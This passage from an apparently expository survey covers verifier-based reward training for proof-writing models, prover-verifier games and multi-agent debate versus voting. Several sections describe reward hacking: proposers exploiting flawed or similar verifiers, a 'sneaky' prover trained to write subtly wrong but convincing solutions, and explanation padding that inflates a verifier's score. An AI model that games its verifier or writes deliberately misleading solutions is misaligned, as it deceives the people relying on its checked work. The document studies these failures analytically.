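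where R_format is 1 for the right format and 0 otherwise, and R_meta is the meta-verifier's score. Because the terms multiply, the right score no longer earns anything if the meta-verifier gives the reasons a 0.

On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the verifier had just been trained to raise the meta-verifier's score, so some rise was likely even if it had only learned what the meta-verifier tends to accept. An independent measure would need experts to read the new analyses.

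The meta-verifier has the same loophole, since its reward depends only on its score and not on the analysis in which it describes the problems it finds. The loophole does less harm here because the verifier's training uses only the meta-verifier's score.

Later projects handle the loophole differently. *ProofVerifier* (2026) leaves it open, since its reward depends only on whether the final verdict matches the label, and relies instead on a wide variety of training proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a meta-verifier that compares each analysis with an expert's account of what is right or wrong in the proof. *LeanPRM* (2026) has no meta-verifier and instead uses Lean to label individual steps. The verifier's reward depends on the share of correct steps it marks as correct and the share of incorrect steps it marks as incorrect, so an invented objection to the ruby line would directly lower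 the reward.

### A reward for admitting flaws

Shao and colleagues next trained the proposer, with the verifier's score as the reward. They noticed that a proposer asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tends to call the proof correct, even when the separate verifier easily finds flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

R = R_format × (0.76 × R_Y + 0.24 × R_Z)

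R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

R_Y is the verifier's score s for the proof, s′ is the score the proposer gives its own proof, and R_meta is now the rating of the proposer's self-assessment.

Suppose the proposer submits the chest solution with 245 emeralds, and the verifier gives it a 0. If the proposer's self-assessment describes the mistake accurately and gives a score of 0, the reward is 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24. If the self-assessment instead gives the solution a 1, the score-agreement term, 1 − |1 − 0|, is 0, and so is the whole reward. The table includes the other main cases, with a meta-verification score of 1 wherever the proposer's score matches the verifier's.

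| Verifier's score | Proposer's own score | Reward for the proof | Reward for self-assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | at most 0.12 | at most 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The proposer receives a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for denying it, and a still higher one for repairing it. Its instructions include the scoring rules and a direction to keep looking for issues and fixing them before it answers. Shao and colleagues describe the aim as making the model aware of its own reward, so that it can reason about how to improve a proof rather than rely on trial and error.

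The reward does not encourage the proposer to express uncertainty in its self-score. If the proposer estimates that its proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and a 40% chance of scoring 0, a self-score of 1 yields 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144 on average, ignoring meta-verification, while a self-score of 0 yields 0.096. A perfect self-score may therefore mean only that the proposer estimates the proof is more likely right than wrong.

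The self-assessment term rewards the proposer for agreeing with the verifier, so it rewards honesty only when the verifier is right. If the verifier misses a flaw and scores the proof 1, a proposer that scores itself 0 because of the flaw gets a reward of at most 0.76, while one that denies the flaw can get the full 1.00.

A strong system may not need the self-assessment term. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained one of Nvidia's Nemotron models with largely the same reward as DeepSeek's, but gave the proof a weight of 1 and the self-assessment a weight of 0. Their system checks proofs with a separate panel of verifier calls, so it has less use for a proposer that can assess itself. The paper doesn't compare the two rewards directly.

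### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the proposer improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and the verifier needs new training examples that contain them. Experts take longer to label such proofs, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling in four steps:

1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports an issue, the meta-verifier makes m assessments, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm the issue.
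3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis reports a legitimate issue, the proof gets a 1. All remaining proofs go to experts or out of the dataset.

As with repeated checks of a solution, running more analyses catches more hidden errors but also raises more false alarms. If each analysis has a 5% chance of inventing an issue in a correct proof, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 32 independent analyses will do so. Without meta-verification, which checks whether reported issues are real, the procedure would have to either mark most correct proofs as flawed or ignore issues that only one analysis reports, even though some of them are real. Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a reported issue is easier than finding it.

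In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling completely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figures. The remaining danger is that every analysis misses a flaw, in which case the proof gets a label of 1 and the next verifier is trained to accept the flawed argument as correct.

In each round, the proposer starts from the trained verifier's parameters. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a model that can both write and check proofs. A single model ends up doing both. Lu and colleagues found that models gain least from checking their own solutions, which is a reason to look closely at who graded the results.

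### What experts graded and what the model graded

Two of the tests relied on DeepSeek's own verifier, and the others on human experts.

| Test | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league, no revision | Own verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas |
| 31 problems from the IMO Shortlist 2024, up to eight attempts in a row | Own verifier | Scores rose with the number of attempts |
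| IMO 2025, high-compute search | Experts | 5 of 6 problems, 83.3% of the points |
| China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) 2024, high-compute search | Experts | 4 of 6 problems and part of a fifth, 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, high-compute search | Experts | 11 of 12 problems and minor errors in the last, 118 of 120 points |

Shao and colleagues tested the proposer on problems from the IMO Shortlist, from which the organisers choose the six for the competition. They ran 32 independent threads for each problem. In each thread, the proposer wrote a proof with a self-assessment, then received its own output and tried to fix the issues it had named. It stopped when it gave its proof a perfect score or had made eight attempts. The average score of the final proofs rose substantially as the limit increased from one attempt to eight. The proof with the best self-score did significantly better than the average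 thread.

Shao and colleagues' test shows that the proposer learned to write proofs that this kind of verifier scores highly and to predict those scores. That is a narrower result than their conclusion that the proposer can reliably tell good proofs from flawed ones. The test scores came from a majority vote over 32 analyses by the final verifier, and training had rewarded the proposer for both skills using the same kind of verifier. A proof with an error that both roles miss would therefore count as a success at every stage. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro has the same weakness, because only DeepSeek's model had trained with such a verifier.

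For the contests, the model ran a much larger search. It wrote 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof. It then took the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, paired each with eight of its analyses, preferably ones that reported issues, and wrote a revised proof for every pair. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 analyses. A full round produces 512 revised proofs, so a problem that used all 16 rounds would need more than 8,000 revised proofs and over half a million analyses of them.

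Experts then graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem. The model scored 118 points on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, where the best human participant scored 90. For every problem the model fully solved, the proof had passed all 64 checks. For the four it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified the real issues itself. This is good evidence that passing every check was a meaningful sign of a correct proof, although it covers only 24 problems.

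The contest scores call for caution because the training data may have included solutions to the problems, which were public before the test. The scores also reflect the training and the search together, and Shao and colleagues don't report what the same search would achieve with a model that lacks the training. On IMO-ProofBench, a benchmark of 60 olympiad-style problems, their own experts graded the model ahead of Google DeepMind's gold-medal version of Deep Think on the basic half and close to it on the advanced half. The other models' scores came from the benchmark's developers, so different people graded the two sides of this comparison.

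Moshkov and colleagues ran a cleaner test of a similar method by entering their system in the 2026 IMO, where the problems were new and official graders marked the proofs. It scored 30 of 42 points, one above the threshold for a gold medal, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Three versions of Nemotron wrote 384 first attempts per problem, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 verifier judgements gave it full marks. In the team's experiments, a second version of the model solved problems that the first could not, while doubling a single version's attempts added little.

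### Training only on verification

DeepSeekMath-V2 uses verification training to prepare a model to judge and reward proofs. This training might also directly make the model better at solving problems. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on problems with final answers.

The experiments used three small Qwen2.5 models. At each step, the model solves a batch of problems several times, and a program labels the answers by comparing them with the reference. The procedure drops problems that the model never solves, then picks equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from a variety of problems. The model then judges whether each solution is correct, and it is rewarded only for judging correctly, not for solving problems. The table compares 1,000 steps of this training with 1,000 steps of ordinary training on final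 answers, and also includes a version that alternates between the two. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks, and length is the average number of tokens per solution.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained to solve | Trained only to verify | Alternating | Length, trained to solve | Length, trained only to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
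| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The models trained only to verify solved about as many problems on average as those trained to solve, and their solutions were much shorter. The differences on individual benchmarks were larger and went in both directions. With 7 billion parameters, the model trained to verify scored higher on the MATH problems (74.7% vs. 70.9%) but much lower on the 2025 AIME (11.7% vs. 18.1%).

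The result is less surprising for the smallest model, because training it to solve problems had hardly improved it either. With a majority vote over 32 samples, it scored 52.2% on MATH before training, 54.2% after training to solve, and 55.2% after training to verify. Verification training may also include a lot of practice at solving, since checking an answer often means redoing the problem.

Chen and colleagues attribute the shorter solutions to better self-checking. They argue that the model detects and corrects likely mistakes and no longer runs checks that change nothing. To test this, they inserted mistakes into the beginnings of solutions to 1,545 problems and had the models continue. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to verify recovered significantly more often than the one trained to solve.

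Chen and colleagues also argue that the benefit is one-way, since learning to solve does not improve verification. This holds for the two smaller models. When they judged another model's solutions, training to solve changed their accuracy by +0.4 and −4.6 percentage points, compared with gains of 16.7 and 5.9 points from training to verify. At 7 billion parameters, the gains were nearly equal, at 4.4 points from training to solve and 5.0 from training to verify. Chen and colleagues did not test larger models or proofs.

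For the largest model, alternating between training on solving and on verifying worked better than rewarding both in the same training step, with an average of 40.3% compared with 37.2%. Training on solving alone gave 38.9%. DeepSeekMath-V2 likewise trains the verifier and the proposer in separate phases.

### Prover-verifier games

The idea of training the two roles against each other predates these systems. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) borrowed it from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrustworthy prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. In their game, the verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier answers yes. The prover therefore has an incentive to help the verifier when the right answer is yes and to mislead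 it when the right answer is no.

The game is meant to produce a verifier that some prover can convince of every correct "yes" answer (completeness) and that no prover can convince of an incorrect one (soundness). Whether it does depends on who commits to a strategy first and when the verifier sees the question. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to any information in its messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that reveal nothing. If the verifier sees the question before choosing a strategy, it can pick "always answer yes" or "always answer no" and ignore the prover. The game works as intended when the verifier commits first and sees the question afterwards, because it then has to prepare for anything the prover might try. If both commit at once, a sound and complete strategy is stable, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover.

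In one experiment, Anil and colleagues used small images, each containing a red or blue plus sign. The verifier could see only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and continued to train the prover to deceive it. Every yes from the verifier was still correct. For comparison, they trained another verifier with a prover that was always trained to help it answer correctly. When that verifier was paired with a deceptive prover, none of its yes answers were correct, because it had learned to rely on the prover's signals instead of checking the image.

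*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the game to grade-school mathematics with models from the GPT-4 family. One prover plays both a "helpful" and a "sneaky" role. It is rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with incorrect solutions in the sneaky role. The verifier is much smaller, with about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. In each round, a new verifier learns to tell correct from incorrect solutions, including the deceptive ones from earlier rounds, and the prover is then trained to convince the new verifier.

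The deceptive solutions became subtler over successive rounds of training. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives the example of a problem in which a father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as three-year-old Aliya. The father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover multiplied 5 by 9 and wrote 36. By the third, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and the father's as 75. Its arithmetic was then correct, but it had used 5 instead of 3 to calculate Shawna's age.

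The game was meant to produce solutions that people can check. Kirchner and colleagues first trained a prover only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and became almost unreadable. When people had 45 seconds to judge a solution, they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones. Training with the game kept solutions as easy to judge as they were at the start, but accuracy rose only half as much. Kirchner and colleagues call this lost accuracy a "legibility tax".

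The legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write solutions that are easier to check, may be avoidable if one model solves the problem and another rewrites the solution for the reader. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries this with a "translator" that makes a fixed solver's solutions easier to check. The translated solutions appeared more legible with no loss of accuracy, but no study has yet confirmed that human readers find them so.

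### How a proposer learns to exploit its verifier

A proposer gets the same reward for a wrong proof that passes the verifier as for a correct one, so training reinforces both, even though neither DeepSeek's proposer nor Nvidia's has a deceptive role.

A simple model shows how a proposer can earn full reward from a flawed verifier while most of its solutions are wrong. Suppose that 2% of the proposer's solutions to a hard problem are correct and the verifier passes all of them, but it also consistently passes a particular 5% of the wrong ones. At first, 6.9% of all solutions pass. If training scales up every kind of passing solution by the same factor until only passing solutions remain, the average reward rises to 100%, but only 2 / 6.9, or 29%, of the solutions are correct. Accuracy has improved, but wrong solutions that pass have grown from about 5% of the output to 71%. The outcome is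 worse if the trick that fools the verifier is easier to learn than the mathematics, or works on many problems.

In one experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, with no check against the true answer, until its performance collapsed and fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct. They then trained a new verifier on the solutions from this collapse and started again. Over successive rounds, the prover generally needed more training steps to find a weakness in the verifier, so retraining on past exploits helps.

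The verifier's size also mattered. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computation withstood every attack after the initial round, for as long as the attacks lasted. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the fourth round. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings. The resemblance is extreme in DeepSeekMath-V2, where the proposer starts from the verifier's parameters. However, DeepSeekMath-V2 also used a meta-verifier and, in its early rounds, expert labels, neither of which was part of Kirchner and colleagues' game.

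Only some flawed verifiers lead to exploitation. Arunkumar and colleagues compared several while tracking the true quality of the model's explanations. One verifier checked whether the model's cited reasons were enough to determine the decision, but didn't penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. Its score from this verifier reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. They also found that a language model judge did not cause this harm, and that verifiers with random errors only slowed learning. A verifier is most at risk of exploitation if it over-rewards something the model can easily produce. In proofs, this could be a confident tone or a thorough-looking layout, the kind of cue that Mahdavi and colleagues' verifier seemed to respond to.

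A team that watches only its own verifier can't see this, because the reward rises either way. Checking with other models may not be enough. At the 2026 IMO, the Nemotron system's internal verifier scored its solutions at about 32 points, and a separate jury of models that Moshkov and colleagues consulted after the contest gave roughly the same score. The official graders gave 30, and the whole difference came from the two problems the system failed to solve. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the overestimate to a blind spot that the models share.

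## Debate in which agents exchange answers

In exchange debate, the agents are one another's only verifiers. If they all miss the same kind of error, as the judges of the Nemotron system did, the procedure cannot expose it.

### The original protocol and its results

In the procedure of Du and colleagues, the agents answer independently, revise after reading one another's solutions, and then vote. If the independent answers count as the first round, n agents in R rounds write n × R solutions and read n × (n − 1) × (R − 1). Over three rounds, three agents write 9 solutions and read 12, while ten agents write 30 and read 180, so reading accounts for most of the computation in large teams.

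Debates lasted longer when the prompt presented the other agents' solutions as "additional advice" than when it asked for an answer based on them. The agents usually came to agree, though nothing guarantees that they will. Du and colleagues found them rather "agreeable" and suggested that training on human feedback may be the reason.

The main results come from a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5, with three agents and two rounds of debate. Each arithmetic problem was an expression with six numbers, such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27.

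| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One answer, then self-review | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Majority vote | 75.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Debate beat a single answer by 14.8 points on arithmetic and 8 points on GSM8K, but the agents wrote six answers per problem instead of one. Any method that combines several samples has this advantage. Majority voting is a fairer control, and debate beat it by 6.8 points on arithmetic and 4 points on GSM8K, although the margins of error overlap on GSM8K. The vote apparently used only three answers, one from each agent. Debate was not compared with a vote over six answers, or over as many answers as could be generated with the same number of tokens.

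Debate can also succeed where a vote on the agents' initial answers could not. For the expression 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26, three agents first answered 236, −214 and 210. After reading one another's work, all three gave the correct answer, 160. This problem lies outside the recoverable headroom because no agent had initially proposed the right answer. However, a few examples can't show how often this happens.

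How software extracts the final answer from a response can decide which method appears better. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K in *Debate or Vote*. With the extraction rules from Du and colleagues' work, debate beat a majority vote by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they instead told the agents to end with the answer in a fixed format, the vote won by 94.0% to 88.7%. The older rules had failed to find the answer in many correct responses. This makes the ChatGPT results weak evidence that debate beats voting, though it doesn't prove that they had the same flaw.

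### Why an exchange need not raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues also developed a theory of why debate adds so little. In their model, an agent has a weight for each possible answer, and it gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to the weight of an answer for every agent that gave it, including itself. If Q(t) is an agent's probability of giving the correct answer in round t, then under certain conditions

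E[Q(t+1) | history] = Q(t)

The left side is the average value of Q in the next round, given everything that has happened so far. Q can rise or fall in any particular debate, but on average it stays the same from one round to the next. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

Suppose three identical agents work on the chest problem, each with a weight of 3 on the correct total of 595 and 2 on the wrong total of 560. Each agent's Q is 3/5, or 60%. After the first round, every agent adds the three answers to its weights, raising its total weight from 5 to 8.

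| Correct answers in round 1 | Probability | New Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |

The probability-weighted average of the new values is exactly 60%, because the gains in accuracy after a lucky first round cancel out the losses after an unlucky one.

The theorem is about the accuracy of a single agent, but a debate ends with a vote. In this example, a vote over the three first answers is right 64.8% of the time, and a vote after one exchange is right 64.2%. The vote gets slightly worse because the agents have seen the same answers and tend to be wrong together. The debate has used six answers, while a vote over five independent answers would be right 68.3% of the time.

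Choi and colleagues prove a matching result for voting. If the correct answer is more likely than any other, a vote becomes almost certain to select it as the number of independent answers grows. But this guarantee is of little use for small teams. With two possible answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, it applies only above 50 agents.

The no-drift result requires that each agent's Q equal the average Q of the agents it reads, including itself. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. If each agent in a ring reads only its two neighbours, the agents see different answers in the first round, so their beliefs diverge and the condition can fail. Agents that differ from the start can also violate it. Choi and colleagues show that the pooled belief of a mixed team still has no drift if all its agents read one another and have the same total weight.

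When agents' total weights differ, their average accuracy can rise or fall. In an invented example, one agent has a weight of 9 on the correct answer and 1 on a wrong one, and another has a weight of 1 on each. Their values of Q are 90% and 50%, for an average of 70%. After they exchange one answer each, the expected values are 86.7% and 60%, for an average of 73.3%. The average rises because the agent with the smaller total weight changes more and was less accurate to begin with. If the first agent's weights were swapped, the average would fall from 30% to 26.7%. Debate between agents with unequal total weights therefore helps if those with larger totals tend to be more accurate.

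The model also leaves out the reasoning behind each answer, so an agent adds 1 for every answer, whether it comes from a sound derivation or a guess. A real agent may find the mistake in a derivation and then reach an answer that no agent has given, such as the 160 in the arithmetic example. In effect, the theorem describes agents that spoil correct answers as often as they repair wrong ones, and agents that can check one another's work should do better.

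In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the agents' average accuracy was only roughly constant. Over five rounds with the Qwen model, it rose from 82.3% to 83.4% on common-sense questions but fell from 77.4% to 72.9% on GSM8K and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. Choi and colleagues call these curves essentially flat, but the nine-point drop on formal logic is too large for that description. The theory is better at explaining why exchanging answers doesn't automatically improve accuracy than at predicting what a given team will do.

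### Debate and voting on the same budget

Voting can be more accurate than debate even when it uses fewer answers. Choi and colleagues gave 300 GSM8K problems to teams of five agents and took a vote on the five initial answers, before any exchange. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the vote scored 94.0%, while debate scored 88.7% after two rounds and 83.3% after five. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the vote scored 87.3%, while debate scored 79.3% after two rounds and 78.0% after five.

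Part of the vote's advantage may come from failed outputs rather than bad reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 75.7% on GSM8K with a single answer, compared with 87.1% for the smaller Qwen model. The larger model scored 94.3% with a vote and 94.0% with debate. It is unlikely to be worse at school mathematics than the smaller one. Responses ended after 512 tokens, so some of its solutions may have stopped before they reached an answer, and a vote can make up for a few missing answers.

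In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared debate with majority voting over the same number of answers. Three agents debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, and the control was a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. They tested 23 open-weight models, from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters, on 100 problems per task. The table shows averages over all 23 models. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge.

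| Task | One answer | Debate, 9 answers | Vote, 9 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on GSM8K, but a vote over nine answers did just as well. The vote was significantly better than debate on CommonsenseQA, and the differences on the other tasks were too small to distinguish from noise.

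Comparing the two methods at an equal number of answers still favours debate, because it ignores the tokens that agents read. Both methods wrote about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many in total, since each agent rereads the others' solutions every round. About 30 independent answers would use the same total. Tokens that a model reads usually cost less than tokens it writes, so the token totals overstate the difference in price. Debate also took 1.6 times as long.

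The averages combine results that differ widely between models. On GSM8K, debate beat the vote 55% to 40% with Mistral 7B and 97% to 90% with Qwen3.5-9B, but lost 78% to 85% with Llama 3.2 3B. Each figure comes from 100 problems, so a gap of a few points could easily be chance, but a gap of 15 points probably isn't. A team choosing a method for one of these models could test both on its own problems instead of relying on the average.

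Ferreira and colleagues also found that agents corrected wrong answers more often (7.6% of cases) than they changed correct answers to wrong ones (4.0%). This drift towards the truth is contrary to the no-drift theorem, so these agents did learn something from one another. Debate still failed to beat the vote because extra independent answers helped at least as much.

Most of the improvement came from the first exchange. Across ten teams, each with three different models, average accuracy over four tasks was 84.6% for a vote without debate, 87.2% after one exchange and 87.0% after four. On GSM8K, accuracy kept rising, from 91.7% without debate to 93.2% after one exchange and 94.5% after four. These comparisons don't hold the number of answers equal, because each exchange adds three.

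### Teams of different models

A team of different models should gain more from debate, since its members are less likely to make the same mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues looked at debates in which the majority was wrong in the first round. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of these majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. This is possibly because the wrong majority in a mixed team is sometimes two weak models outvoting a strong one, which can then persuade them with a good solution.

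Even so, debate scored lower than voting when both used the same mixture of models. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine independent answers, three from each member. Debate averaged 88.4% and voting 89.4%, a difference of 1.04 points (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). On a second set of problems, the difference was 0.93 points. On GSM8K alone, debate was 1.1 points behind.

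The high rate of overturned majorities counts only wrong majorities that were corrected, so it is compatible with this loss. Suppose the first majority is right on 90% of problems. If debate overturns 63.7% of the wrong majorities, accuracy rises by 6.4 percentage points, but overturning about 7% of the correct majorities would cancel that gain. A vote over nine answers can also correct a wrong majority among the first three.

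Some mixed teams did better. Debate beat voting by 0.44 points in teams of three strong models, a small but statistically significant lead. In teams of five agents, built from four models with the weakest used twice, debate beat voting by 2.8 points on MMLU but lost by 1.25 points on GSM8K. With so many combinations of teams and tasks, one or two wins could be due to chance.

Giving agents different instructions did not work as well as using different models. When Ferreira and colleagues gave the agents contrasting personalities, average accuracy on GSM8K was 88.5%, compared with 91.2% for debate without personalities. Near-identical personalities lowered accuracy even more, so the loss seems to come from playing a role at all, not from the contrast between roles.

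### Token limits that distort comparisons

Debate transcripts grow with every round and may no longer fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. In Ferreira and colleagues' first runs, the transcripts outgrew the windows of five models that write long chains of reasoning. When seven copies of Qwen3.5-27B debated GSM8K problems, at least 93% of the responses in the last round were empty, and the scoring software counted them as wrong. Overall, debate appeared 1.84 points worse than voting. After Ferreira and colleagues enlarged the windows and reran the affected tests, the difference was 0.06 points.

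A different limit, on response length, made voting look worse than it was on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Debate first led the vote by 3.2 points over the 23 models, a difference that was not statistically significant. The software had wrongly restricted some reasoning models to 4,096 tokens per response instead of 40,960. Independent answers often ran out of tokens mid-derivation, whereas a debating agent could build on the others' answers and finish sooner. With the correct limit, debate scored 54.3% and the vote 54.9%.

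Both errors were as large as many of the gains that papers attribute to debate. A comparison is hard to interpret without the number of empty or unfinished responses for each method.

### How often agents abandon correct answers

An agent might improve its answer by reconsidering a problem, even without seeing other solutions. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated the effect of reconsidering from the effect of seeing other solutions, using teams of ten identical agents that answered each problem three times and then voted. In the debate condition, each agent read the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine before each revision. In the noise condition, it read reasoning about unrelated problems instead. In isolated self-correction, it received only its own previous answer. All three conditions produce 30 answers per problem, so debate should do better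 than the other two if seeing the other agents' solutions helps.

The mathematics test was GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and less common numbers. The Qwen results cover 1,017 problems and the others cover 100 each, with three runs per model.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 25.6% | 24.7% | 19.7% |
| Debate | 58.8% | 20.7% | 39.3% |
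| Noise | 63.2% | 31.3% | 40.3% |
| Isolated self-correction | 61.0% | 48.3% | 41.0% |
| Tokens per problem, debate | 18,240 | 23,816 | 17,809 |
| Tokens per problem, self-correction | 5,396 | 10,707 | 5,335 |
| Correct answers abandoned in debate | 6.9% | 70.0% | 10.9% |
| Wrong answers corrected in debate | 18.8% | 10.7% | 8.0% |

Debate performed worst of the three conditions for every model and used two to three times the resources of isolated self-correction. The performance differences for Llama are too small to be significant. Qwen did better when shown reasoning about other problems than when shown reasoning about the problem at hand. Bertalanič and Fortuna note that the unrelated solutions may have served as examples of how to do the arithmetic rather than as pure noise.

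Models usually gain little from revising their work without feedback, so the large gains over a single answer need a separate explanation. The instructions limited each response to four short lines and 350 tokens, which leaves little room for calculations with large numbers. With Qwen, at least one of the ten first answers was correct on only 39.7% of the problems. After two rounds of isolated revision, that share rose to 70.3%. A vote over the first answers could not have reached 61.0%, so revision clearly beat voting in this test. The extra rounds probably helped by giving the model more room to calculate, which would also explain why the other agents' solutions were unnecessary.

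The rates in the last two rows of the table show how debate affects individual agents. If agents correct a share r of their wrong answers and abandon a share d of their correct ones, accuracy stops changing when it reaches r / (r + d). For Qwen this point is 0.188 / (0.188 + 0.069), or 73%. Its agents were only 56.1% accurate after the third round, so debate was still improving their answers, though less than isolated revision improved the team's result. An agent that abandons most of its correct answers each time it revises can't stay accurate, however good its first answer was. For Ministral the point is only 13%, and its agents ended at 14.4%.

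In 100 cases, Ministral agents solved a problem through isolated self-correction but not through debate. At least one of the ten debating agents had the right answer in the first round in 96 of these cases. In 56, most of them did, so a majority vote before the debate would have been right.

The 70% of correct answers that Ministral lost on GSM-Hard probably includes many unfinished responses, so it does not measure how often the other agents persuaded the model to change its answer. Ministral wrote longer responses after reading the other solutions and could reach the 350-token limit before it stated an answer. Under the same limit on a set of hard multiple-choice questions, 82.2% of its responses were invalid. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the limit to 1,024 tokens for those questions only, Ministral abandoned 14.8% of its correct answers on them and corrected 17.7% of its wrong ones.

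### Conformity

The other two models show clearer signs of conformity, the tendency to adopt an answer because other agents gave it. In debates on GSM-Hard, Qwen agents adopted the most common answer from the previous round 73.4% of the time and Llama agents 58.4%. On average, 83.5% of the Qwen agents agreed at the end of a debate, compared with 73.0% after isolated self-correction. The debating team was less accurate, so some of the additional agreement must have been on wrong answers.

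The lower accuracy after debate is better evidence of conformity than the adoption rate alone, because the most common answer is often correct and a careful agent would also choose it. On the multiple-choice questions, where Qwen's adoption rate was 85.5%, debate scored 60.7% and isolated self-correction scored 66.7%.

Limiting what the agents read had little effect. When each Qwen agent saw two other solutions instead of nine, the adoption rate on GSM-Hard was still 69.4%. A higher temperature made the first answers more varied but raised the adoption rate by 3.4 points. In a preliminary test, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had the highest rate, at 95.4%, so a larger model isn't necessarily more independent.

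The agents' confidence scores also barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Unequal certainty can improve a debate when the more certain agents are usually right, as in the example with weights of 9 and 1. In this debate, each agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the others saw the most confident answers first. After three rounds, Qwen agents reported an average confidence of 97.9% but were right 56.1% of the time. Average confidence was only 2.4 points higher for correct agents than for wrong ones.

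### Training agents for debate

Debate could beat voting if agents kept more of their correct answers. Choi and colleagues tested a version in which an agent never changes a correct answer. On GSM8K, this raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score after five rounds from 83.3% to 96.7%, above the 94.0% from voting. This version needs to know the correct answer, so it shows an upper limit and isn't a usable method.

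Choi and colleagues then used the majority answer in place of the correct one. In one version, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the majority in the previous round. In another, an agent adopts the majority's answer with a probability of 30%. Both scored 91.3%, much higher than ordinary debate but lower than the vote. This is unsurprising, since both versions improve debate by making it follow a vote more closely.

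Training could instead make an agent better at deciding when to change its answer. A model that has practised only solving problems alone may not be good at using other agents' solutions. Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning and uncertainty-guided training both prepare models for debate. In principle, rewarding an agent for giving a correct answer after an exchange would encourage it to repair mistakes and keep correct answers. Rewarding it for accurately estimating its own certainty would help the other agents decide when to defer to it.

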